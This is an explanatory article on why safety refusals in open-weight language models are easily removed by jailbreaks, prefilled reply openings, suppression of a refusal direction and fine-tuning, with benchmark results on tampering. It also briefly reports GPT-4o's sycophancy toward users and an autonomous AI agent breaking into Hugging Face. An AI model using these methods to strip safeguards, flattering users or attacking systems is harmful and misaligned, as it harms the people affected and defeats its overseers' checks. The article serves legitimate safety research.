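# Why safety training is easier to bypass in open-weight language models, and what content moderation APIs add

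## What changes for safety when a model's weights are public?

An open-weight language model, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its provider's servers, and people reach it only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Developers of both kinds train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the provider of a closed model can also monitor how customers use it, close accounts, and filter inputs and outputs. One filtering tool is a moderation API, which takes text or images and returns scores or labels for categories of harmful content.

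Open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Open-weight models are also widely used. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

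### Weights, training and refusal

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8-gibibyte file, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes, an amount ordinary laptops can have.

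Developers set a model's weights in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The gpt-oss models were trained on trillions of fragments, and the larger model's training run took 2.1 million processor-hours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers then have a hard time removing it.

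A model fresh from pretraining continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Post-training teaches it to do both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update to the weights makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

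Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model generates a refusal from the same weights, and by the same process, as any other reply. The weights file contains no separate mechanism that checks a request before the model answers it. A model that refuses a question may still have the knowledge needed to answer it, because learning to refuse does not erase that knowledge.

### Open weights and open source

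People often call any downloadable model "open source", a term Hall describes as an "imprecise but evocative shorthand". Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that places few demands on users, but most developers of downloadable language models publish the weights and withhold the training data and training code. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licence conditions. Their report describes a scale of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights, data and code that anyone can use without restriction.

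James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that publishing weights alone amounts to "open distribution". Outsiders can run the model but cannot see what went into it or why it behaves as it does. This makes the model hard for researchers to audit, but it is much less of an obstacle to removing the model's refusals, because the weights needed to do so are public. The important distinction for misuse is therefore whether people can download the model.

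### Jailbreaks, tampering and where safeguards sit

A user can get past a trained refusal by jailbreaking the model or tampering with it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It leaves the weights unchanged, and both open and closed models are vulnerable to it. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) in a way that weakens its safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can attempt it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They add that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe when released.

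Closed models can also be tampered with. Some providers sell fine-tuning of their closed models through an API, and researchers have used such services to weaken safeguards. But the altered model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can inspect it or switch it off.

Safeguards can be model-level, meaning they are held in the weights, like trained refusal, or system-level, meaning they are outside the weights, like filters, usage monitoring and account bans. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, used both kinds for its model GLM-5.3. It trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026. Z.ai then published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. People who download the weights get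 the refusal training, but the screening and monitoring are separate systems that Z.ai cannot make them run.

A developer can publish a filter alongside its model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists this as a useful measure against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and says other companies can build the filter into their products. The institute also warns that users can trivially disable the filter. The filter is a separate program, so the model can run without it.

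### Four routes from a model to its user

Who controls the system-level safeguards depends on where the model runs. The table covers the four routes by which an open-weight model can reach people.

| Route | Who sees requests | Who can filter them | Who can ban users | Who can fix a flaw | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for everyone on the service | Developer, from its own service |
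| A third-party host | Host, within its privacy terms | Host | Host | Host, if it installs a corrected version | Host, from its own servers |
| A product built on the model | Product company and any host it uses | Product company and any host | Product company | Product company or its host | Product company, from its product |
| A private machine | Only the user | Only the user, who can also remove the filter | Nobody | Only the user, by installing a corrected version | Nobody |

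Developers of open-weight models often run the first route themselves. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, a Brookings Institution researcher explains that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, can keep selling access through its API and subscriptions after releasing the weights. Moonshot has the same powers over that service as the provider of a closed model, but a user it bans can find the same model on another company's servers or download it. A closed provider's ban is far more effective because the user has no public copy to fall back on.

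On the second route, a hosting company runs the model, and the developer no longer sees how people use it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts models from many developers on a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that it does not share this data, and that the developers cannot get into the accounts where AWS runs their models. Under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may use automated detection to find activity that breaks its own rules or the model developer's. A developer whose open-weight model has a flaw can publish a corrected version, but the host decides whether to load it.

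Products built on open-weight models put another company between the developer and the user. According to the essay *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, the coding tool Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through a host, Fireworks AI, and Cursor's million users could not see which model was writing their code. If someone had found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K2.5, those users would not have known that it affected them, and would have depended on Cursor or Fireworks AI to act. OpenAI anticipated such arrangements when it released gpt-oss, telling companies that in some contexts they would have to add their own safeguards to match the system-level protections on its hosted models.

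A user who runs a model on their own machine is its only operator, and much the same is true in a cloud account they rent and control. Very large models are harder to run this way. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at the compression OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, holding its weights alone would take about twenty 80-gigabyte processors. Most people who want a model that large will use a host, which can refuse them. Models the size of gpt-oss-20b don't have this limit.

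### One model that came back and one that cannot

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday and had realized by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours and required no action from ChatGPT's users.

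In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it from the hosting platform Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If someone discovered a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could release a corrected model and ask people to switch, but it could not change or delete the copies they had already downloaded. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has kept or reposted.

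The comparison is limited because sycophancy is a fault of manner and judgement rather than a failed refusal, and nobody has shown that gpt-oss-120b has a fault that calls for a recall. OpenAI's checks also missed GPT-4o's sycophancy before launch, so the episode is weak evidence for closed providers' testing, but OpenAI could still correct the model afterwards. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) makes the same distinction in the context of counter-terrorism: a closed model's developer can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it and for what, whereas nobody can recall a published file.

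OpenAI knew that attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals, and that it could not revoke access or add protections after release. Before releasing the weights, it therefore fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, for biological, chemical and cyber harm. Its internal safety group concluded that even with their refusals gone, these versions fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability, and OpenAI relied on that finding to justify the release.

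### What open weights are good for

These risks do not make publishing weights a mistake. People who run a model on their own machines can keep sensitive data there, and researchers can study its internals, as they did with DeepSeek R1. Downstream developers can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to train. Users also depend less on a provider's decisions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. The company first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.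 Users can also lose access to a provider's models when there is no attack. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it had to disable both for all its customers.

### The argument and its weak points

In the same statement, Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. It therefore doesn't rely on trained refusal alone. It tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can monitor usage and shut down jailbreaks that succeed. A developer that releases a model's weights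 can do none of this for copies on other people's computers.

Trained refusal is one imperfect layer of protection. Publishing the weights exposes that layer to tampering, and the provider can no longer add other layers for people who run the model elsewhere.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the most prominent industry reply, an open letter whose signatories include Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. It accepts that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while an open model has a broad community looking for its flaws. More people with access to the weights may well find more faults, but finding a fault does not fix every existing copy, and a person who deliberately removed a model's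 refusals will not install a version that restores them.

The argument is more open to challenge on two factual questions. The first is tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives tampering while the model stays capable. If developers could make refusal durable enough, losing outer layers such as filters and monitoring would matter less. The second is how much those outer layers stop in practice. If they let most determined users through, a closed model is little safer than an open one.

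## Why is trained refusal so easy to undo?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its knowledge of their subjects in place, so someone who tampers with the model only has to weaken its tendency to refuse.

Even deleting dangerous text before pretraining may not remove the knowledge. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes, where the researchers controlled everything the model read. Telling a user what a drug does counted as safe, even when the effect was harmful, because patients need to know about side effects. Naming a drug that would cause a particular harm counted as unsafe. The researchers deleted all the unsafe text, pretrained a model on the rest and then taught it to refuse unsafe requests. It refused direct requests, but gave harmful answers in 31% of tests that steered its reply past the usual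 refusal, and in 43% after fine-tuning on harmless examples. Because it had learned which effects each drug causes, it could also work out which drug would cause a given effect. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. The model had only 135 million parameters and its world was far simpler than real text, so the percentages mean little outside the experiment. The mechanism could still apply to real models, since much dangerous knowledge is ordinary knowledge put to another use.

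Researchers have proposed several explanations for why refusal is so easy to undo when the underlying knowledge remains. These concern the opening words of a reply, the model's internal activations, how its weights change during fine-tuning, and the size of the pretraining data.

### Refusal in the first few words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a reply, the model gives every possible token a probability of coming next. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities between base models, which have only been pretrained, and their aligned versions, which have also been through post-training. The probabilities differed mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment.

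They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, calculated separately at each position:

KL = Σ P_aligned(v) × ln [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both models see the same request and the same reply so far. The result is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities, and large if the aligned model assigns high probability to tokens that the base model gave low probability. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

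As a simplified example, suppose a reply can open with either a refusal or anything else. If the base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the aligned model does so 99% of the time, the divergence at the first token is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.22 nats. If, further into the reply, the base model gives one of two continuations a probability of 50% and the aligned model gives it 55%, the divergence there is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.50), or about 0.005 nats. In this example, safety training has changed the first position more than 400 times as much as the later one, measured by divergence.

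Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and calculated the divergence along those answers for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. It was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 near the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on, so later tokens do change, but much less.

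A model can pass a safety test even if training has changed only how its replies begin. The probability of a particular harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. This protection can fail when the model doesn't choose the opening itself. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than 50% as the supplied text got longer. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine can supply the start of its replies in the same way.

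The reverse experiment used base models, which had received no safety training, and started their replies with a refusal. Base Llama 2 normally gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but this dropped to 2% when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma, the figure fell from 85% to 1%. The models had learned from human writing how to continue a refusal once it had begun, so a developer could make them look safe by teaching them the first few words.

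Safety training takes this shortcut partly because of the examples it uses. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example responses don't begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening to penalise.

Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal also gets weaker later in the reply. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. Early tokens feed into the prediction of every later token, so the weights that shape the opening receive corrections from many positions. A late token contributes only its own correction, which the long context before it dilutes further.

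*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that the later part of a refusal leaves little to learn. The training error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. A token at 10% has an error of 2.3, and a token at 99% has an error of 0.01. If the base model can already finish a refusal, almost all of the correction goes to the words that start one. This fits the experiment with base models well. The signal-fading account applies to everything a model learns in post-training, so on its own it doesn't explain why refusal should be more fragile than other trained behaviour. But Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token, and in the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 50%, so the proof explains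 the general tendency better than the exact pattern.

Fine-tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples, its token probabilities changed most there, and six updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. When they constrained the fine-tuning to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the rate stayed below 5%. This is good evidence that refusal depends heavily on those tokens. The constraint does little to protect published weights, however, because whoever fine-tunes them can leave it out.

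The KL comparison measures everything that post-training changed, not only refusal. Safety training also need not be shallow. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that builds safety into a model's written reasoning, and reports divergence that stays high throughout the response to safety-related requests.

### Refusal as a direction inside the model

At each layer of a model, the activations form a long list of numbers. A "direction" is a fixed pattern of higher and lower values across that list, and researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present. Saying that refusal depends on one direction means that a single pattern largely determines whether the model refuses.

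Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a pattern of internal activity that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In Llama 2, the default system prompt still prevented most harmful answers after the pattern was suppressed.

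Removing the refusal direction barely changed the models' general ability. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9% before, and 90.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 91.2%. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the largest model in each family lost one to three and a half points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test covers subjects close to refusal, such as misinformation and stereotypes. If most of the mechanisms behind refusal also supported the model's other abilities, suppressing refusal would have damaged those abilities too. The near-identical scores are some of the clearest evidence that a model can stop refusing without losing its knowledge.

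The same direction may help explain some jailbreaks. In the smallest model, Arditi and colleagues examined a string of text that prevented refusal when added to a harmful request. The string weakened the refusal direction until the activations resembled those for a harmless request. Because they examined only one string on one model, the result shows only that a jailbreak can work this way.

The researchers present their result as proof that such a direction exists, but they leave open what it represents, which might be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models carry separate signals for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact, so the model answers a request it has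 registered as harmful.

Other researchers have questioned whether a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. Each kind had its own direction, and most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

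Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Suppression was more selective, since removing the safety direction left the model still declining roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues worked with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their findings mean that refusal is more complicated than one direction but not much harder to undo, because five dimensions are still very few in a model whose activations have thousands.

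### Why harmless fine-tuning can erode refusal

People can fine-tune a model on harmful examples to remove its refusals, but refusals can also weaken when the examples contain nothing harmful. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on school mathematics raised it to 3.3%. Gemma 7B's rate never went above 3% on the same three tasks, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model as well as the task.

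*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins with an argument for why fine-tuning should not erode refusal at all. Training moves a model with n weights through an n-dimensional space. If refusal depends on only d of those dimensions, a step in a random direction has about d/n of its squared length in them. For ten sensitive dimensions out of a billion, that is one part in 100 million, so fine-tuning on mathematics should miss them.

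Their explanation for why it doesn't is the Alignment Instability Condition, which requires three things to hold together:

1. A safety behaviour such as refusal is very sensitive to changes in a few dimensions of the weights and barely sensitive to changes in the others.
2. The first fine-tuning step almost entirely avoids the sensitive dimensions.
3. The path then bends towards them, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

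In the theory, the bending acts like steady acceleration. An object accelerating steadily from rest covers a distance proportional to the square of the time, and the drift into the sensitive dimensions likewise grows with the square of training time. The damage to refusal grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with the fourth power of training time. Training for twice as long does 16 times the damage, so this smooth process could look like a sudden collapse.

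Springer and colleagues prove that the drift, weighted by how sensitive refusal is to it, is at least γt²/2 − εt, ignoring higher-order terms. Here t is training time, γ is the strength of the bending, and ε is the small overlap between the first step and the sensitive dimensions. The bound is informative only when t exceeds 2ε/γ, and the approximation breaks down when t is large, so the result applies to a window early in training. The main proof also assumes that the model perfectly matches its developer's safety targets before fine-tuning, although the researchers say a weaker assumption would be enough.

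Their experiments support the theory only in part. Sensitivity did concentrate in a few dimensions. When models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters were fully fine-tuned, the overlap between the weight changes and those dimensions separated most of the dangerous training sets from the benign ones. The overlap predicted much less for LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added weights. The researchers did not measure the bending itself, which still requires too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains theoretical.

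They also write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their results include exceptions. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 1.11 on a five-point harmfulness scale before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics. They call the damage "structurally inevitable", but this applies only to models and tasks that meet the condition, and it doesn't establish how many do.

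### A broken route from recognition to refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied what harmless fine-tuning changes inside a model. In their account, pretraining gives the model internal representations of harmful content, and safety training connects those representations to a refusal at the output. They say harmless fine-tuning damages this connection but leaves the representations and the ability to refuse intact.

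Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 harmless examples. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 6% to 75%. A version of Llama with extra safety training, which had given no harmful answers beforehand, reached 86%. The rate still went above 50% when they chose the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. This is evidence against an earlier explanation, that the harm comes from a minority of harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety.

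To see where refusal fails, the researchers translated the activations at each layer into words, as if that layer were the last. In the safe model, refusal words overtook compliant ones in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. The researchers then copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one as it began its reply. Copying the final layer restored 97% of the lead that refusal words had held, but almost nothing happens between that layer and the choice of word, so copying it more or less copies the choice. Copying earlier layers had a smaller effect, a more informative result because it suggests that the two models diverge late.

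How quickly refusal returns is the better evidence that the mechanism behind it is intact except for one broken link. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero in both models. Without further training, starting the reply with an apology cut Llama's rate from 86% to 35% in one version and from 60% to 2% in another. Since an apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, the model must still have had what it needed to carry on refusing.

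Guo and colleagues also argue that safety is much more fragile than general ability, but their evidence for this is less convincing. Full fine-tuning on the same 100 examples cut Llama's MMLU score from 69% to 55%, a large drop for so little training. With LoRA, the score held at 68% and the rate of harmful answers fell from 6% to 2%. Part of what they measured in full fine-tuning may therefore come from a rough training run. With 5,000 examples, however, the rate of harmful answers reached 45% even with LoRA.

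### The pull of pretraining

Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this imbalance makes safety training easy to undo. They argue that further training tends to move a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program. A program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. A token predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token predicted with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model on several datasets then amounts to compressing all of them with one limited program, and the largest dataset influences that program most. They derive that when a small new dataset changes the program, compression of each old dataset gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's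 size.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, so the weaker spring stretches further. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the same disturbance would shift the model 1,000 times as far from its safety training as from its pretraining.

One of the theory's two predictions is resistance, meaning that it should be easier to train a model back towards its starting point than away from it. Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training backwards gave a lower training error in every comparison, across three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and three datasets. Some gaps were clear, such as 0.167 against 0.235, but others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against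 0.1721. Training error is also only an indirect measure of how easily behaviour changes.

The other prediction is rebound, meaning that the more safety training a model has had, the faster it should fall back when someone trains it the other way. The researchers gave models different amounts of safe data and then a smaller amount of unsafe data. Models with more safe data started with better scores, but their scores dropped faster and ended up worse before the decline levelled off. The drop was steeper in larger models (the comparison ran from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the logic using the spring analogy, in which heavier safety training moves the model further from its resting state and so makes the restoring force stronger.

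Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes the data have a particular statistical distribution, and that they lacked the resources to test elasticity over a model's full pretraining and post-training. Guo and colleagues' results also provide some evidence against rebound. They gave one version of each model 256 extra safety examples and another version 10,000. Under the theory, the second version should fall further, but it ended up safer in all four comparisons, across two models and two harmless datasets. The tests aren't equivalent, since Ji and colleagues used unsafe data to push the models back, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest that rebound is not a general rule.

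### Where the accounts agree and where they compete

In all of these accounts, refusal depends on something small: a few tokens, a few directions, a few dimensions of the weights, or a small share of the training data. The accounts also partly describe the same thing at different levels. The model settles on its first token in the late layers that Guo and colleagues identified, and Qi and colleagues found most of the divergence at that token. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found could be part of the route that breaks.

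Ji and colleagues attribute the fragility to the imbalance between pretraining and safety data, but *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a rebound without mentioning the amount of data. In its equations, the rebound depends on the model's current output probabilities and gets stronger as they concentrate on fewer possible replies. The rebound works in both directions, so a strongly misaligned model should also be easy to pull back. The theory also predicts that a model that has lost its safety training will relearn it faster than it first learned it. This fits the ten-example recovery, which is hard to explain if the model is simply returning to its pretraining. The equations rely on an approximation that holds only over short periods of fine-tuning.

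Both geometric studies found that a few dimensions matter far more than the rest, though they also disagree about whether the danger exists before fine-tuning or fine-tuning creates it. Springer and colleagues place safety in a region of sharp curvature, where small changes to the weights do great damage. Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes the curvature about 100 times flatter across most of the network, and that harmless fine-tuning then sharpens it again, by a factor of 11 in part of the last layer.

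Researchers use "deep" alignment in two senses, which causes some confusion. Qi and colleagues use it for safety training that reaches later tokens. They found that a model trained this way lost less of its refusal to harmless fine-tuning, though harmful fine-tuning could still break it. Ji and colleagues use it for more safety training overall, which they expect to make refusal decline faster under fine-tuning. They could both be right, because a developer can add more training without changing which tokens it affects.

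Most of the evidence comes from small models:

| Study | Account | Model sizes, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Shallow alignment | 7 billion |
| Arditi and colleagues | Refusal direction | 1.8 to 72 billion |
| Joad and colleagues | Several refusal directions | 7 to 9 billion |
| Springer and colleagues | Alignment Instability Condition | 1.7 and 3 billion |
| Guo and colleagues | Refusal routing | 7 and 8 billion |
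| Ji and colleagues | Elasticity | 0.5 to 13 billion |

The refusal direction is the only explanation with evidence from models of 70 billion parameters or more. Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion, is almost 40 times the size of the largest model in the table. Ji and colleagues' comparison suggests that bigger models rebound more strongly, but it only covers models up to 7 billion parameters, and extending the trend to a model 400 times that size would be guesswork.

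## How much easier are open-weight models to misuse, by measurement?

If refusal depends on as little as those experiments suggest, tampering should work on nearly every open-weight model and only slightly reduce its ability. Researchers have tested this on dozens of models. Measuring how open-weight models compare with closed ones is harder, because closed models can also be jailbroken, some of them quickly.

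### Nine kinds of tampering on 21 models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) designed *TAMPERBENCH* to standardise tests of tamper resistance, because the inventors of different defences had each chosen their own attacks and measures of success. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against attack. The team subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering: six forms of fine-tuning on harmful material, two on harmless material, and one that altered the model's internal activations but not its weights. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings, as a patient attacker might, and kept the most harmful result that stayed within a limit on how much ability the model lost.

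StrongREJECT, an automated grader, scored each answer to a harmful request between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. A model could score 0.74 by answering every request fairly well, or by refusing about a quarter of them and answering the rest in full, so the score isn't the percentage of requests the model complied with.

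Heavy tampering can produce a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left, so Hossain and colleagues counted only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%. When they lifted this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B produced by one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and its answers would have been of doubtful use.

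With the cap in place, all 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Worst-case scores favour the attacker because they take the best of up to 360 attempts per model. But these undefended models also averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious attacks, so their high scores don't depend on a single attack method.

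The worst-case score is less informative about how much the tampering added, since the post-trained version of Mistral 7B scored 0.64 before any tampering. The score also depends on how well the answers are written. Post-trained Llama models ended up with higher scores than their base versions even though the two refused about equally often, apparently because the post-trained models wrote better answers.

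The five hardened models did little better than the rest. The best, hardened with a method called TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against 45% for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. On the two post-trained models, four of the defences changed the average score under malicious attack by at most 0.04. Some defences did help against a deliberately weakened attack, and one cut the score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers had tuned it for that attack. The same kind of attack at full strength still produced scores of 0.82 or more.

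In a smaller follow-up, larger models were no harder to tamper with. One form of harmful fine-tuning brought Llama 3 70B to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3 32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller version. A second attack, which the team ran only on the Qwen models, gave 0.88 and 0.89. Two models and two attacks are weak evidence for a trend with size, but they are evidence against the idea that scale alone protects refusal.

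### What a model can do once it stops refusing

MMLU-Pro covers general academic knowledge, while someone planning an attack needs knowledge of particular subjects. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine that knowledge with willingness to answer in a single measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous-knowledge questions × compliance rate

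The researchers measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model gives to the four options, so refusals don't affect the accuracy score. To measure compliance, they used a language model to help write a separate set of 1,111 openly harmful questions, and an automated grader judged whether each reply complied. The safety gap is the difference in the product of accuracy and compliance before and after someone removes the safeguards.

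If a hypothetical model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests, its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If tampering raises compliance to 95% without changing the model's accuracy on the knowledge questions, the figure becomes 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, which is 19 times as high. The safety gap is the difference between the two figures, 0.63.

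The real results for Llama 3 on biology are similar. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, and after removal they complied with as many as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, which fits the earlier finding that a model can stop refusing without losing its knowledge.

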